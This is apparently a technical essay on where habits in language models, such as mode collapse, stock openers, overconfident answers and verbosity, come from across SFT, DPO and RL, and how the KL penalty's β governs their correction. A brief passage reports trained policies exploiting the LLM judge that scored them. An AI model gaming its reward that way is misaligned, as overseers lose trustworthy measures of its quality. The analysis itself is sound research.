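### text-davinci-002 and the number 97

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher known as Janus reported that when asked "are bugs real?", OpenAI's text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer to this question, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When Janus changed a sentence in the middle of the reply, the model usually returned to the same ending, that each individual must decide whether to believe in bugs. Like the confident tone in the LLaMA experiments, the hedge had become automatic and had little to do with the model's knowledge.

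Janus also asked models for a random integer between 0 and 100. An older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, but text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. With other prompts, its most likely number changed, and that number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%.

The original title wrongly attributed the behavior to RLHF. The assumption seemed reasonable because maximizing a reward tends to concentrate probability on a few responses. Janus added a correction after several people said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and wrote that dozens of people had discussed the behavior for months without questioning the assumption. OpenAI later listed the training method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained the model's successor,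 text-davinci-003, with RLHF. That model did not settle on 97 when given the same prompt, though some users found its poetry even narrower.

A finished model's habits are weak evidence about which training stage produced them. Human preferences influenced text-davinci-002 because ratings decided which samples it would imitate. Keeping only top-rated responses can remove variety before training starts, and a model trained to imitate them will reproduce the narrow range that is left. The comparison with davinci was also loose, since text-davinci-002 descended from a different base model.

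### Comparing checkpoints of the same model

A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages directly. The main examples are the open model families OLMo and Tülu.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree". The models often chose the same word. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". Parikh also gave the prompts to checkpoints from three open training pipelines and measured how often each checkpoint gave the most common answer from the 105 models.

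In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured diversity by how much the responses differed in meaning. They followed two versions of OLMo 3 7B: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table gives Parikh's shares, and its last two rows give this diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

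| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Most common answer, OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Most common answer, Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Diversity left, OLMo 3 7B Think | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Diversity left, OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

SFT accounts for the largest change in every row, though the Instruct model also lost a good deal of diversity during DPO. But the developers started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity, so this round of SFT raised diversity to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the Instruct demonstrations, which came from a wider range of sources than the two teacher models used for Think.

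Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This suggests that reward training doesn't have to narrow a model's output, but the result may not hold for rewards based on human preferences, which tend to favor particular styles.

Some of the lost diversity is harmless, because a model becomes less diverse when it stops giving varied wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, about 83% of the decline in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. They also found that the Think model's wording on story prompts was much more varied than the base model's while the content of its stories was more alike, so counting words can give a misleading measure of diversity.

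Parikh's figures need a similar adjustment. A base model often fails to answer at all, so part of the jump at SFT comes from learning to reply with one word. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that each model assigned to about six common answers in each category. The base models already ranked the panel's favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the 32B model, SFT strengthened this preference from pretraining. The favorite still ranked first in 68% of categories, but its share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%.

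The 32B base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Repetition in the demonstrations does not obviously explain the increase after SFT, because only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word. Parikh found that a simulated random-word tool in the training data returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, but it did so only 21 times, and the link to the model's answers is a correlation. The smaller OLMo and Tülu models never gave the word at any stage.

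### The case for preference training

The best-known habit of this kind is ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025) considered preference training a possible source, but the evidence was indirect. Comparing a chat model's word counts with those in human writing shows that the model overuses a word, but not which training stage caused it.

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted uses of *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin for "not X, but Y", which readers in both languages associate with chatbots. Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as human writers. Among open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, density was higher after SFT than in the base model in all five families tested, and higher still after DPO in both families with a published DPO checkpoint. In the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, preferred responses were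 15% and 27% more likely, respectively, to contain the construction than rejected ones.

This pattern suggests that imitation introduces the habit and preference training strengthens it. But Peng and colleagues did not retrain any model without the construction in its data, so they cannot attribute the rise to a particular stage or dataset. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for human writers and at least 2.4 for every commercial model. Most of the commercial models' overuse must therefore come from something these checkpoints lack.

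### Whether imitation has to narrow a model's output

The SFT loss itself does not favor narrow output. Lambert explains that minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing KL(demonstrations || model), the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty, so a model has a high loss if it leaves out anything the demonstrators often wrote.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this into a bound. Let C be the probability that two responses sampled independently for the same prompt are identical. Then

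|C(demonstrations) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(demonstrations || model)

so a model that imitates well enough must repeat itself about as often as its demonstrators repeat one another. To test this, they fine-tuned four small models, which had already gone through instruction tuning, on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four began with median repetition rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, models that were initially too varied and models that were too uniform both moved toward the human level.

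The bound concerns diversity relative to the demonstrations. If two teacher models wrote all the demonstrations, or a filter kept only top-rated samples, a model that imitates them well will reproduce their narrowness. Skobelev and colleagues found that a model trained on too little data can end up either more or less varied than its demonstrators, depending on where it started. The narrowing therefore more likely comes from the choice of demonstrations than from imitation itself, which is consistent with what happened to the OLMo Instruct model.

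### Flaws and conventions

Developers want many of these habits. Lists suit instructions, and answering before explaining saves the user time. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's output also became less toxic, because they had learned ChatGPT's caution along with its layout. Lambert explains the intuition behind the KL penalty in similar terms, saying that the reference model has a style the developer would like to stay close to.

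Peng and colleagues distinguish useful habits from tics by asking whether the context calls for the expression. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just upgraded the CPU and seen no improvement. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the sentence introduces that idea only to reject it. They had a language model apply this test to 307 uses by commercial models, and people checked the labels. About 46% of the uses served a purpose, 53% were correct but unnecessary, and four were defective. In a small sample of 33 uses by human writers, 64% served a purpose and 33% were unnecessary.

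By this standard the flaw is the model's failure to distinguish between contexts. Banning the construction would remove nearly as many useful instances as useless ones. Other habits can also be flaws in response to one prompt and not another. A confident tone is right when the model gives Darwin's birth year but wrong when it gives the poet's. Three paragraphs of background may help with a question about Victorian verse but are padding when the user wants a date. Stock compliments like "Great question!" are harder to defend in any context.

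### Concentrated and diffuse habits

Habits also differ in how they appear in a model's probabilities. A concentrated habit is a choice at a single position where the alternatives have almost no probability. Examples are text-davinci-002's reply about bugs and an SFT model that opens 98% of its answers with "Great question!". Anyone who samples a few responses will notice such a habit.

A diffuse habit is a modest excess at many positions, none of which looks unusual. Length is an example. Suppose readers would be best served by a model with a 20% chance of stopping at the end of each paragraph, which gives an average response of five paragraphs. An SFT model with a 10% chance of stopping will write ten on average, although its chance of continuing at each paragraph break is only 90% instead of 80%. The method of Lin and colleagues would miss this difference because it counts a position as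 unchanged when the most probable choice is the same, and here both models will most probably continue. The Mandarin construction is also diffuse. Even the commercial model that uses it most does so less than once per 1,000 characters, so the excess shows up only in a count over many responses.

An SFT model's answer about the poet can have both kinds of habit. The model usually decides to assert a year instead of admitting ignorance within the first few words, where it gives "I don't know" almost no probability. If the model then adds two paragraphs about women's education in the nineteenth century, that padding results from many small choices to keep writing. The KL penalty for removing each habit also differs, because it depends on how far the probabilities have to move at each position and how many positions have to change.

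## What the KL penalty charges for correcting a flaw

A better response displaces a flawed one only if its extra reward outweighs the flawed one's head start in the reference. The formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives the exact rate of exchange. For a given prompt, let g be a good response and f a flawed one. Dividing the optimum's probability for g by its probability for f cancels Z(x), and taking logarithms leaves

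ln[optimum(g) / optimum(f)] = ln[reference(g) / reference(f)] + (r(g) − r(f)) / β

The odds of g against f are the probability of g divided by the probability of f. Under the optimal policy, the logarithm of these odds equals their logarithm under the reference model plus 1/β times g's reward advantage over f.

At the optimum, moving a little more probability from f to g would raise the reward and the penalty by the same amount. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from this condition.

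### The reward advantage a correction needs

The good response becomes the likelier of the two only if

r(g) − r(f) > β · ln[reference(f) / reference(g)]

Suppose the SFT model abstains on 1% of questions like the one about the poet and names a year on the other 99%. The identity also holds for groups of responses that earn the same score, so we can treat all the years as one flawed response. Even odds then require abstention to have a reward advantage of β times ln 99, or about 4.6β. That is 0.46 at a β of 0.1 and 0.09 at a β of 0.02. At a β of 0.1, every further 0.23 of advantage multiplies the odds of abstaining by ten.

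The reward needed for a correction grows with the logarithm of the correction's rarity. At a β of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.69 if the SFT model abstained once in a thousand responses and 1.4 if it abstained once in a million. No reward can raise the probability of a response to which the reference gives a probability of exactly zero, but a language model's output layer never produces an exact zero. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, which it may not, because a policy that abstains once in a million responses may never produce an abstention to be rewarded.

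An overconfident reference policy therefore makes learning harder even if its most likely actions stay the same. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with agents whose reference policy, fitted to demonstrations, predicts an average action and a spread around it. The experiment fixed the average actions, which earned 60% of the best possible performance, and varied only the spread. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL terms and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

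The threshold formula also predicts the β at which a policy will switch from one response to another. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) presents a small example with two good answers, one scoring 0.75 and the other 1.0. The reference gave the better answer about a seventh of the probability of the other. The formula predicts a switch at a β of about 0.13, and the trained policies changed their preference between 0.15 and 0.10.

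### When the reward is indifferent

If g and f have the same score, the last term of the identity is zero whatever β is, and the optimum keeps the reference's odds. GX-Chen and colleagues draw this conclusion for correct answers to math problems, which usually all score 1, but it applies equally to habits. If a program checks only whether the final answer is right, and opening with "Great question!" doesn't affect that, an SFT model that uses the opener 98% of the time has an optimum that also uses it 98% of the time, whether β is 0.1 or 0.001.

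*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes how, under a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy approaches the reference restricted to passing responses as β approaches zero. The relative probabilities of those responses stay the same, so the policy keeps everything the check ignores, including tone, layout and favorite words. If β is exactly zero, the objective gives the same score to every policy that always passes, so it would not remove the opener either. Any change in the opener would then be a side effect of training.

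The scale of the reward matters as much as β, since only their ratio appears in the formula. Multiplying every score by ten changes the optimal policy in the same way as dividing β by ten. A β of 0.02 with one reward model can therefore penalize more strongly than a β of 0.1 with another.

### From raters' preferences to odds

Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have a natural scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share α of raters prefers g to f, the difference in reward is ln[α/(1−α)]. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, put this into the identity and obtained

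optimum(g) / optimum(f) = [reference(g) / reference(f)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

The theorem covers RLHF and DPO, and assumes that training uses the true proportions of raters and optimizes the objective perfectly. The table shows the theorem's results for an SFT model that abstains 1% of the time.

| β | Agreement needed for even odds | If 60% prefer abstention | If 70% prefer abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
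| 1 | 99% | 66 to 1 for naming a year | 42 to 1 for naming a year |
| 0.5 | 91% | 44 to 1 for naming a year | 18 to 1 for naming a year |
| 0.1 | 61% | 1.7 to 1 for naming a year | 48 to 1 for abstaining |
| 0.02 | 52% | 6 million to 1 for abstaining | Over 10¹⁶ to 1 for abstaining |

When β is 0.1, a flaw that is still more common than the corrected output nearly disappears if ten more raters in a hundred prefer the correction. When β is 0.02, almost any majority in favor of the correction is enough to make the flaw nearly disappear. Real training cannot be this sensitive, because a reward model's estimate of the difference between 52% and 50% of raters preferring the correction is mostly noise.

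If every rater preferred abstention, the odds of abstaining would be infinite at the optimum. A dataset with one rater per comparison may look unanimous, but a single vote is only a rough estimate of the proportion of raters who prefer abstention. Most preference datasets record either one rater's choice or the majority's choice, so they don't contain the α used in the formula.

Chen and colleagues used one dataset that records how raters split to calculate how often an ideal policy would give the preferred response the higher probability. For four open models, the figure was between 93% and 99% at the median β they considered, far above what the trained models achieved. On that evidence, the ideal policy preserves fairly few wrong orderings, and most of the errors they found in trained models must have another cause.

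*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises the opposite concern, that a weak KL penalty can suppress minority preferences. It puts the usual β for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference model likes two responses equally and 80% of people prefer one, the optimum at a β of 0.1 gives that response 99.9999% of the probability, so the response the minority prefers almost never appears. This matters for a question about how to reduce income inequality, where people have different values, but less for the poet example, where a model that always abstains is better than one that abstains in proportion to the share of people who prefer abstaining.

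Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that β has two jobs. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy between policy and reference, which is large when the policy writes text the reference finds improbable, minus the policy's entropy, which measures the variety of its output. They give each part a coefficient, keeping β for the cross-entropy and using a for the entropy. The log-odds at the optimum are then

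(β · ln[reference(g) / reference(f)] + r(g) − r(f)) / a

The entropy coefficient a divides every term in the log-odds, so it changes how lopsided the odds are but not which response is more likely. Of the two coefficients, only β affects the reward advantage needed for even odds. The flawed response's initial advantage therefore comes from the cross-entropy part of the penalty, which β scales.

### The price in nats

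The threshold concerns the reward for one response against another. A developer may also want to know how much divergence a whole correction uses up. Suppose a behavior appears in a share p of the reference's responses. The cheapest way to remove it entirely is to drop those responses and scale up the rest in proportion. Every remaining response becomes 1/(1−p) times as likely as before, so the divergence is

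−ln(1 − p)

Any other way of removing the behavior produces a larger KL divergence, because it also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining responses. For an opener that the SFT model uses 98% of the time, the minimum divergence is 3.9 nats, which subtracts 0.39 from the objective at a β of 0.1 and 0.08 at a β of 0.02.

Dymetman gives the price of a partial correction as well. If a share q of the reference's responses is good and the policy is to raise it to m, the smallest possible divergence is

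m · ln(m/q) + (1 − m) · ln[(1 − m)/(1 − q)]

For abstention that starts at 1%, this gives the following prices, along with the reward advantage at which the optimum settles on each share.

| Share of abstentions | Divergence (nats) | Advantage at β = 0.1 | Advantage at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
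| 100% | 4.61 | No finite advantage | No finite advantage |

Raising the share of abstentions from 1% to 10% takes only about 3% of the divergence needed to reach 100%. Removing the last traces of the flaw also adds little divergence in total, but the penalty per unit of probability moved grows without limit. The optimum therefore always retains a small remnant of the flaw, though at low β it may be too small to observe.

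These amounts are small compared with the divergence that developers have allowed. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for short continuations, at least twice what removing the opener requires. But other changes to the policy also add divergence, and optimizing the objective favors the changes that increase reward most per nat.

### Concentrated and diffuse habits have different prices

When a habit is spread across a response, the KL divergence from removing it adds up sentence by sentence. Suppose an SFT model has a 20% chance of using an unwanted construction in each of 20 sentences, independently of the others. Removing the construction adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, per sentence, for a total of 4.5 nats. This is slightly more than the divergence from removing the opener, which is nearly certain to appear but occurs at only one position.

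The comparison changes if readers dislike each occurrence separately. The average response contains four of these constructions, so removing them adds about 1.1 nats of KL divergence per occurrence, against 4.0 for the opener. Halving the chance of the construction in each sentence, from 20% to 10%, adds 0.73 nats in total, a sixth of the divergence added by removing it completely.

Correcting excess length can require only a small KL divergence. Raising the chance of stopping after each paragraph from 10% to 20%, as in the earlier example, halves the average response to five paragraphs. The divergence at each stopping point is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.044 nats, for an average total of 0.22 nats per response. With a β of 0.1, a reward that fell by just 0.012 for each paragraph would make the 20% stopping rate optimal. If a model remains long-winded after reward training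 with such a penalty, the KL term is therefore unlikely to explain much of the excess length.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, conclude more generally that a KL penalty tends to restrain longer parts of an output more strongly. They divide the output into content, such as a worked solution, and decisions, such as whether to stop or try again. A 300-token solution contributes 300 terms to the penalty, while the decision after it contributes one. If the policy departs from the reference by a similar amount at every position, the penalty restrains the content about 300 times as strongly. Their support for this is mainly mathematical, because their multiplication experiments compared reinforcement learning with SFT and did not compare different KL penalties.

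Their condition about similar departures matters for inherited flaws. Abstaining is a decision in roughly their sense. When the policy begins with "I" instead of "She", it incurs nearly the whole penalty at that word, since the SFT model would probably also continue with "don't know". But the SFT model was almost certain to write "She", so this one word can add 4.6 nats to the penalty, far more than halving the length of the response would. The penalty depends on both the number of positions where the policy departs from the SFT model and how certain the SFT model was at each.

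### Questions the model cannot tell apart

The formula for the optimum treats every prompt separately, as if the policy could learn a different response to each one. For a question about an obscure person, this gives a policy that no model could follow. Suppose the SFT model has narrowed the poet's birth to ten equally likely years, and the reward is +1 for the right year, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The right year has a 9.9% probability under the reference model. At a β of 0.1, the formula multiplies that year's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the optimal policy gives the right year almost every time, even though nothing in the model's knowledge distinguishes it from the other nine.

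A model must assign the same response probabilities to questions it cannot tell apart. If the reference does too, averaging the penalized objective over a group of such questions only replaces each response's score with its average over the group. The formula therefore applies to these average scores. Any particular year is right for one in ten of these questions, so its average score is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−1), or −0.8. Abstention has an advantage of 0.8, which multiplies its odds by e⁸ at a β of 0.1, taking them from 99 to 1 against to about 30 to 1 in favor.

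Without a penalty, a policy under this reward should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. At a β of 0.1, the expected reward for abstaining must be 0.46 higher than for naming a year to overcome the reference's 99-to-1 preference for naming one. This happens only when the chance of being right is below 27%. When the chance is between 27% and 50%, the optimal policy still mostly answers, although abstaining would give it a higher expected reward. At a β of 0.02, the threshold is 45%, close to the 50% that applies without a penalty. Above a β of about 0.22, the optimal policy mostly names a year even when it is certain to be wrong.

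If wrong answers score 0 instead of −1, the average score for naming a year rises to +0.1, which is better than abstaining. The reward and the reference model then both favor naming a year, so no value of β makes abstention more likely. At a β of 0.1, the odds of naming a year rather than abstaining rise from 99:1 to about 270:1, and lowering β raises them further. Lowering β can help only if the reward penalizes wrong answers.

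More generally, Korbak and colleagues note that a given model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman explored the consequences with three-token sequences that pass if the first and last tokens match. The reference could use both earlier tokens to choose the last one, but the trained policy could use only the token immediately before it. The ideal policy would keep all nine passing sequences. At a β of 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At a β of 0.1, the best policy found put 97% on a single sequence.

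This toy model is much more limited than a real language model, which has access to the whole text. But it shows a drawback of weakening the penalty that the formula alone does not reveal. If a policy cannot drop the bad responses while keeping all the good ones, a very low β can replace an inherited flaw with a lack of variety.

### No discount for better calibration

Calibration means that a model's expressed confidence matches how often it is right. Teaching the SFT model to abstain when asked about the poet improves its calibration, but the KL penalty is the same as for any other change of that size. Raising the chance of a useless phrase from 1% to 50% would result in the same penalty of 1.61 nats.

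The penalty does discourage some changes more than others. If a nonsense string has a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, a policy that always produces it incurs a penalty of 69 nats, compared with 4.6 for one that always abstains. But the penalty depends entirely on the reference probabilities, and the SFT model learned to abstain at a rate that reflects what its demonstrators knew.

Ideally, the penalty would be small for changes that improve calibration and large for other departures from the reference model. Tuning β cannot achieve this because β multiplies the penalty for every change by the same number. A value low enough to let the model correct its false confidence also lowers the penalty for exploiting errors in the reward model. A compromise may exist for a particular model and reward, but it may be sensitive to β, as the confidence thresholds of 27% and 45% suggest.

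### Bias or prior

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) argues that the reference biases the outcome even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Its ideal is a policy that produces each response in proportion to people's preference for it. When β is 1, the standard objective multiplies those preferences by the reference's probabilities. If 70% of people prefer abstention and the SFT model abstains 1% of the time, the optimal policy abstains only 2.3% of the time. The reference still influences the outcome when KL is replaced with other divergences of the same general family.

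Proportional output is a debatable ideal for factual questions, where 70% may be as wrong a target as 2.3%. The objection to the reference model holds either way. At any positive β, two responses with equally accurate scores can have very different probabilities at the optimum because one resembles the demonstrations more closely.

Xiao and colleagues also sampled pairs of responses from two models and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that differences in length explain part of this. Long responses also differ in many incidental word choices, so a model can give one a far higher probability than another even when it has no strong habit. How strongly the reference model favors an inherited flaw therefore depends on the combined probability of all the responses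 that have it.

An experiment by Xiao and colleagues provides a good argument for keeping a reference model. They replaced it with a reward for variety, which in theory produces the ideal proportions, but OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, then wrote unnatural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token is on average, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. On the larger Llama 2 7B, perplexity was only 7.15 without the reference model and 5.48 under the standard penalty. Xiao and colleagues then restored the reference model only for responses to which it assigns low probability.

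In the Bayesian interpretation, bias toward the reference is expected, because the reference is the prior and a prior is supposed to influence the conclusion. If the reward is noisy evidence about which response is best, a policy that discarded everything the reference had learned would lose useful information, like a doctor who diagnoses from one unreliable test and ignores how rare the disease is. The reference encodes grammar, facts and the usual form of an answer, none of which a policy could learn from scratch using the reward model.

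This argument supports having a prior better than it supports the particular prior in use. Developers usually take the SFT model as the reference because it is available and already writes well. Its 99-to-1 preference for naming a year comes from demonstrators who could look the answer up, so it isn't evidence that naming a year is better. The KL penalty enforces the SFT model's well-founded preferences about English grammar, but it also enforces its badly founded ones about what to say when it doesn't know the answer.

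The Bayesian reading also doesn't settle how strong the prior should be. In ordinary inference, the reliability of the evidence determines how far it moves the conclusion, but here a developer decides that by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such choices. If the reward were perfect, the only reason left for a prior would be to preserve variety.

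### Which flaws survive at common values of β

Some current training uses much weaker KL penalties than the early RLHF experiments did. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used no KL penalty by default. It also tested weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but none of them stopped the policies from exploiting the judge that scored them. The table shows the share of responses that have a flaw at the optimum, for rewards on the scales used above.

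| Flaw and how the reward treats it | SFT model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a year with a 10% chance of being right; errors score −1 | 99% | 3% | Almost 0 |
| Names a year with a 40% chance of being right; errors score −1 | 99% | 93% | 0.4% |
| Names a year with a 10% chance of being right; errors score 0 | 99% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Opens with "Great question!"; 55% of raters prefer answers without it | 98% | 87% | 0.2% |
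| Opens with "Great question!"; the reward ignores it | 98% | 98% | 98% |

At a β of 0.1, the penalty strongly protects habits that are nearly universal in the SFT model and that readers only mildly dislike. It also protects guesses that are somewhat too risky. It does little to preserve habits that readers clearly dislike, or habits like excess length that small changes at many positions can correct. At a β of 0.02, the penalty alone preserves very little that lowers the reward. At 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.005 is enough for a response to overcome 99-to-1 odds against it in the SFT model.

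The third and fifth rows barely change with β because the flaw either raises the reward or doesn't affect it. If a flaw persists under a very weak penalty even though it clearly lowers the reward, training probably didn't reach the optimum, perhaps because the policy almost never produced the better response.

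## Whether errors of the reference model survive training

Even with β set to zero, two obstacles to correcting a flaw would remain. Training starts from the SFT model's weights and ends after a limited number of updates, and an algorithm that learns from the policy's own responses can't reward a response the policy never produces. The finished model looks much the same whatever caused the flaw to survive, so the few informative experiments change only the penalty, the reference model or the starting weights.

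### How rarely DPO reverses a wrong ranking

The most direct measurements concern DPO. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They tracked ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In a run with Pythia, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of the SFT model's wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. The training loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs that the SFT model already ranked correctly.

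Four public preference-trained models did no better. On a dataset with several raters per pair, they ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, compared with the 93% to 99% calculated for an ideal policy. Adjusting for length raised their accuracy to 53% or 54%.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 explains how the loss can fall so far without changing many rankings. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, let

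c = ln[reference(l) / reference(w)]

so that c is positive when the reference ranks the pair wrongly. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is no higher than −log σ(βc). The reason is that the loss depends on the policy's log-odds for w plus c. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, the two terms cancel, and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The ranking reverses only when the policy's log-odds have risen from −c to zero, and by then the loss has to be lower.

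The last column of the table shows how strongly a training step still pushes on the pair's log-odds at the moment of reversal, compared with the start of training.

| Reference's lead for the rejected response | β | Loss at which the ranking reverses | Gradient left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 nats (99 to 1) | 0.1 | 0.49 | 77% |
| 20 nats | 0.1 | 0.13 | 24% |
| 50 nats | 0.1 | 0.007 | 1.3% |
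| 50 nats | 0.01 | 0.47 | 76% |

If an SFT model names a year 99 times for each time it abstains, the log-probability of naming a year is 4.6 nats higher than that of abstaining, and DPO with a β of 0.1 can close that gap with a moderate fall in the loss. Closing a gap of 50 nats requires a loss near zero, which a model trained on noisy human choices is unlikely to reach without memorizing them.

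Leads of that size are common when two whole responses are compared. If the preferred response is 25 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-probability by an average of 2 nats, the reference model puts it 50 nats behind because of length alone. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones. Most of the rankings that DPO failed to reverse may therefore reflect length and incidental wording, and the figure of under 10% probably overstates how hard it is to correct a habit that depends on a few words.

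### Scaling the reference term

To see how the reference model affects training, Chen and colleagues multiplied c in the DPO loss by a factor γ and trained Pythia models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2. Ordinary DPO uses γ = 1. Setting γ to 0 removes the reference model from the loss, although training still starts from the SFT model.

γ should matter because, when the reference ranks a pair wrongly, a higher γ means the loss must reach a lower value before the ranking reverses. For a pair with a βc of 2, the loss must reach 0.69 when γ is 0, 0.13 when γ is 1, and 0.018 when γ is 2. A higher γ also weakens the initial push to correct the ranking, because the loss treats the pair as if the policy had already made progress on it.

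The results complicate the simple case against the reference model. Chen and colleagues measured each model's win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its responses, on 500 prompts. When γ, the weight on the reference model, was 1.25 or higher, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. At lower values, among models whose parameters were far from the SFT model's, those that ranked more pairs correctly won fewer comparisons. The same pattern appeared during ordinary DPO training.

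For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It compares the probabilities of two fixed texts, and the policy may never write either of them. They also cite work in which DPO lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, which can rank the pair correctly while moving probability to text no rater has seen. For example, a model could rank "I don't know" above "1874" and still answer "1873".

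### Varying β with the starting model fixed

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran DPO on each SFT model at several values of β, using that model as both the starting point and the reference. They trained on UltraFeedback, about 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The table shows the results for an SFT version of Mistral 7B. The implicit reward is β · log(policy/reference), the quantity that the DPO loss trains. The score is a length-adjusted rating on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the model's responses with its own.

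| β | Pairs the implicit reward ranks correctly | Pairs the policy ranks correctly | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

The implicit reward was about equally accurate at every β, so the models had learned much the same preferences. Lowering β let those preferences outweigh the reference model's bias toward the wrong response in more pairs. The net gain in ranking accuracy corresponds to about a tenth of the pairs that the SFT model had ranked wrongly at a β of 0.1, which is close to Chen and colleagues' result, and to nearly half at 0.005. Since all the runs started from the same weights, this is good evidence that the reference term itself preserves wrong rankings at the values of β that DPO developers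 had been using.

The score peaked at a β of 0.01 and then dropped. For a second model, Tulu 2 7B, it peaked at 0.02, and at 0.005 the model degenerated. Weaker penalties also introduced a new flaw. Responses grew longer because training had sharply reduced the probability of the token that ends a response. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the loss, the Mistral model ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly, but it scored lower than the best DPO model and its responses averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for the best DPO model and 205 for the SFT model.

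These results describe only rankings and overall quality, so they do not show what happened to any particular flaw, such as false confidence or a stock opening phrase.

### Responses that training never samples

DPO can learn from a preferred response that the policy would never have written, because the response is already in the dataset. Reinforcement learning usually trains on responses that the current policy generates (on-policy sampling). Goldberg pointed out that such training can't reward abstention if the model never produces "I don't know".

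The problem is easy to quantify in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how far the update raises or lowers that response's probability. If all the responses earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

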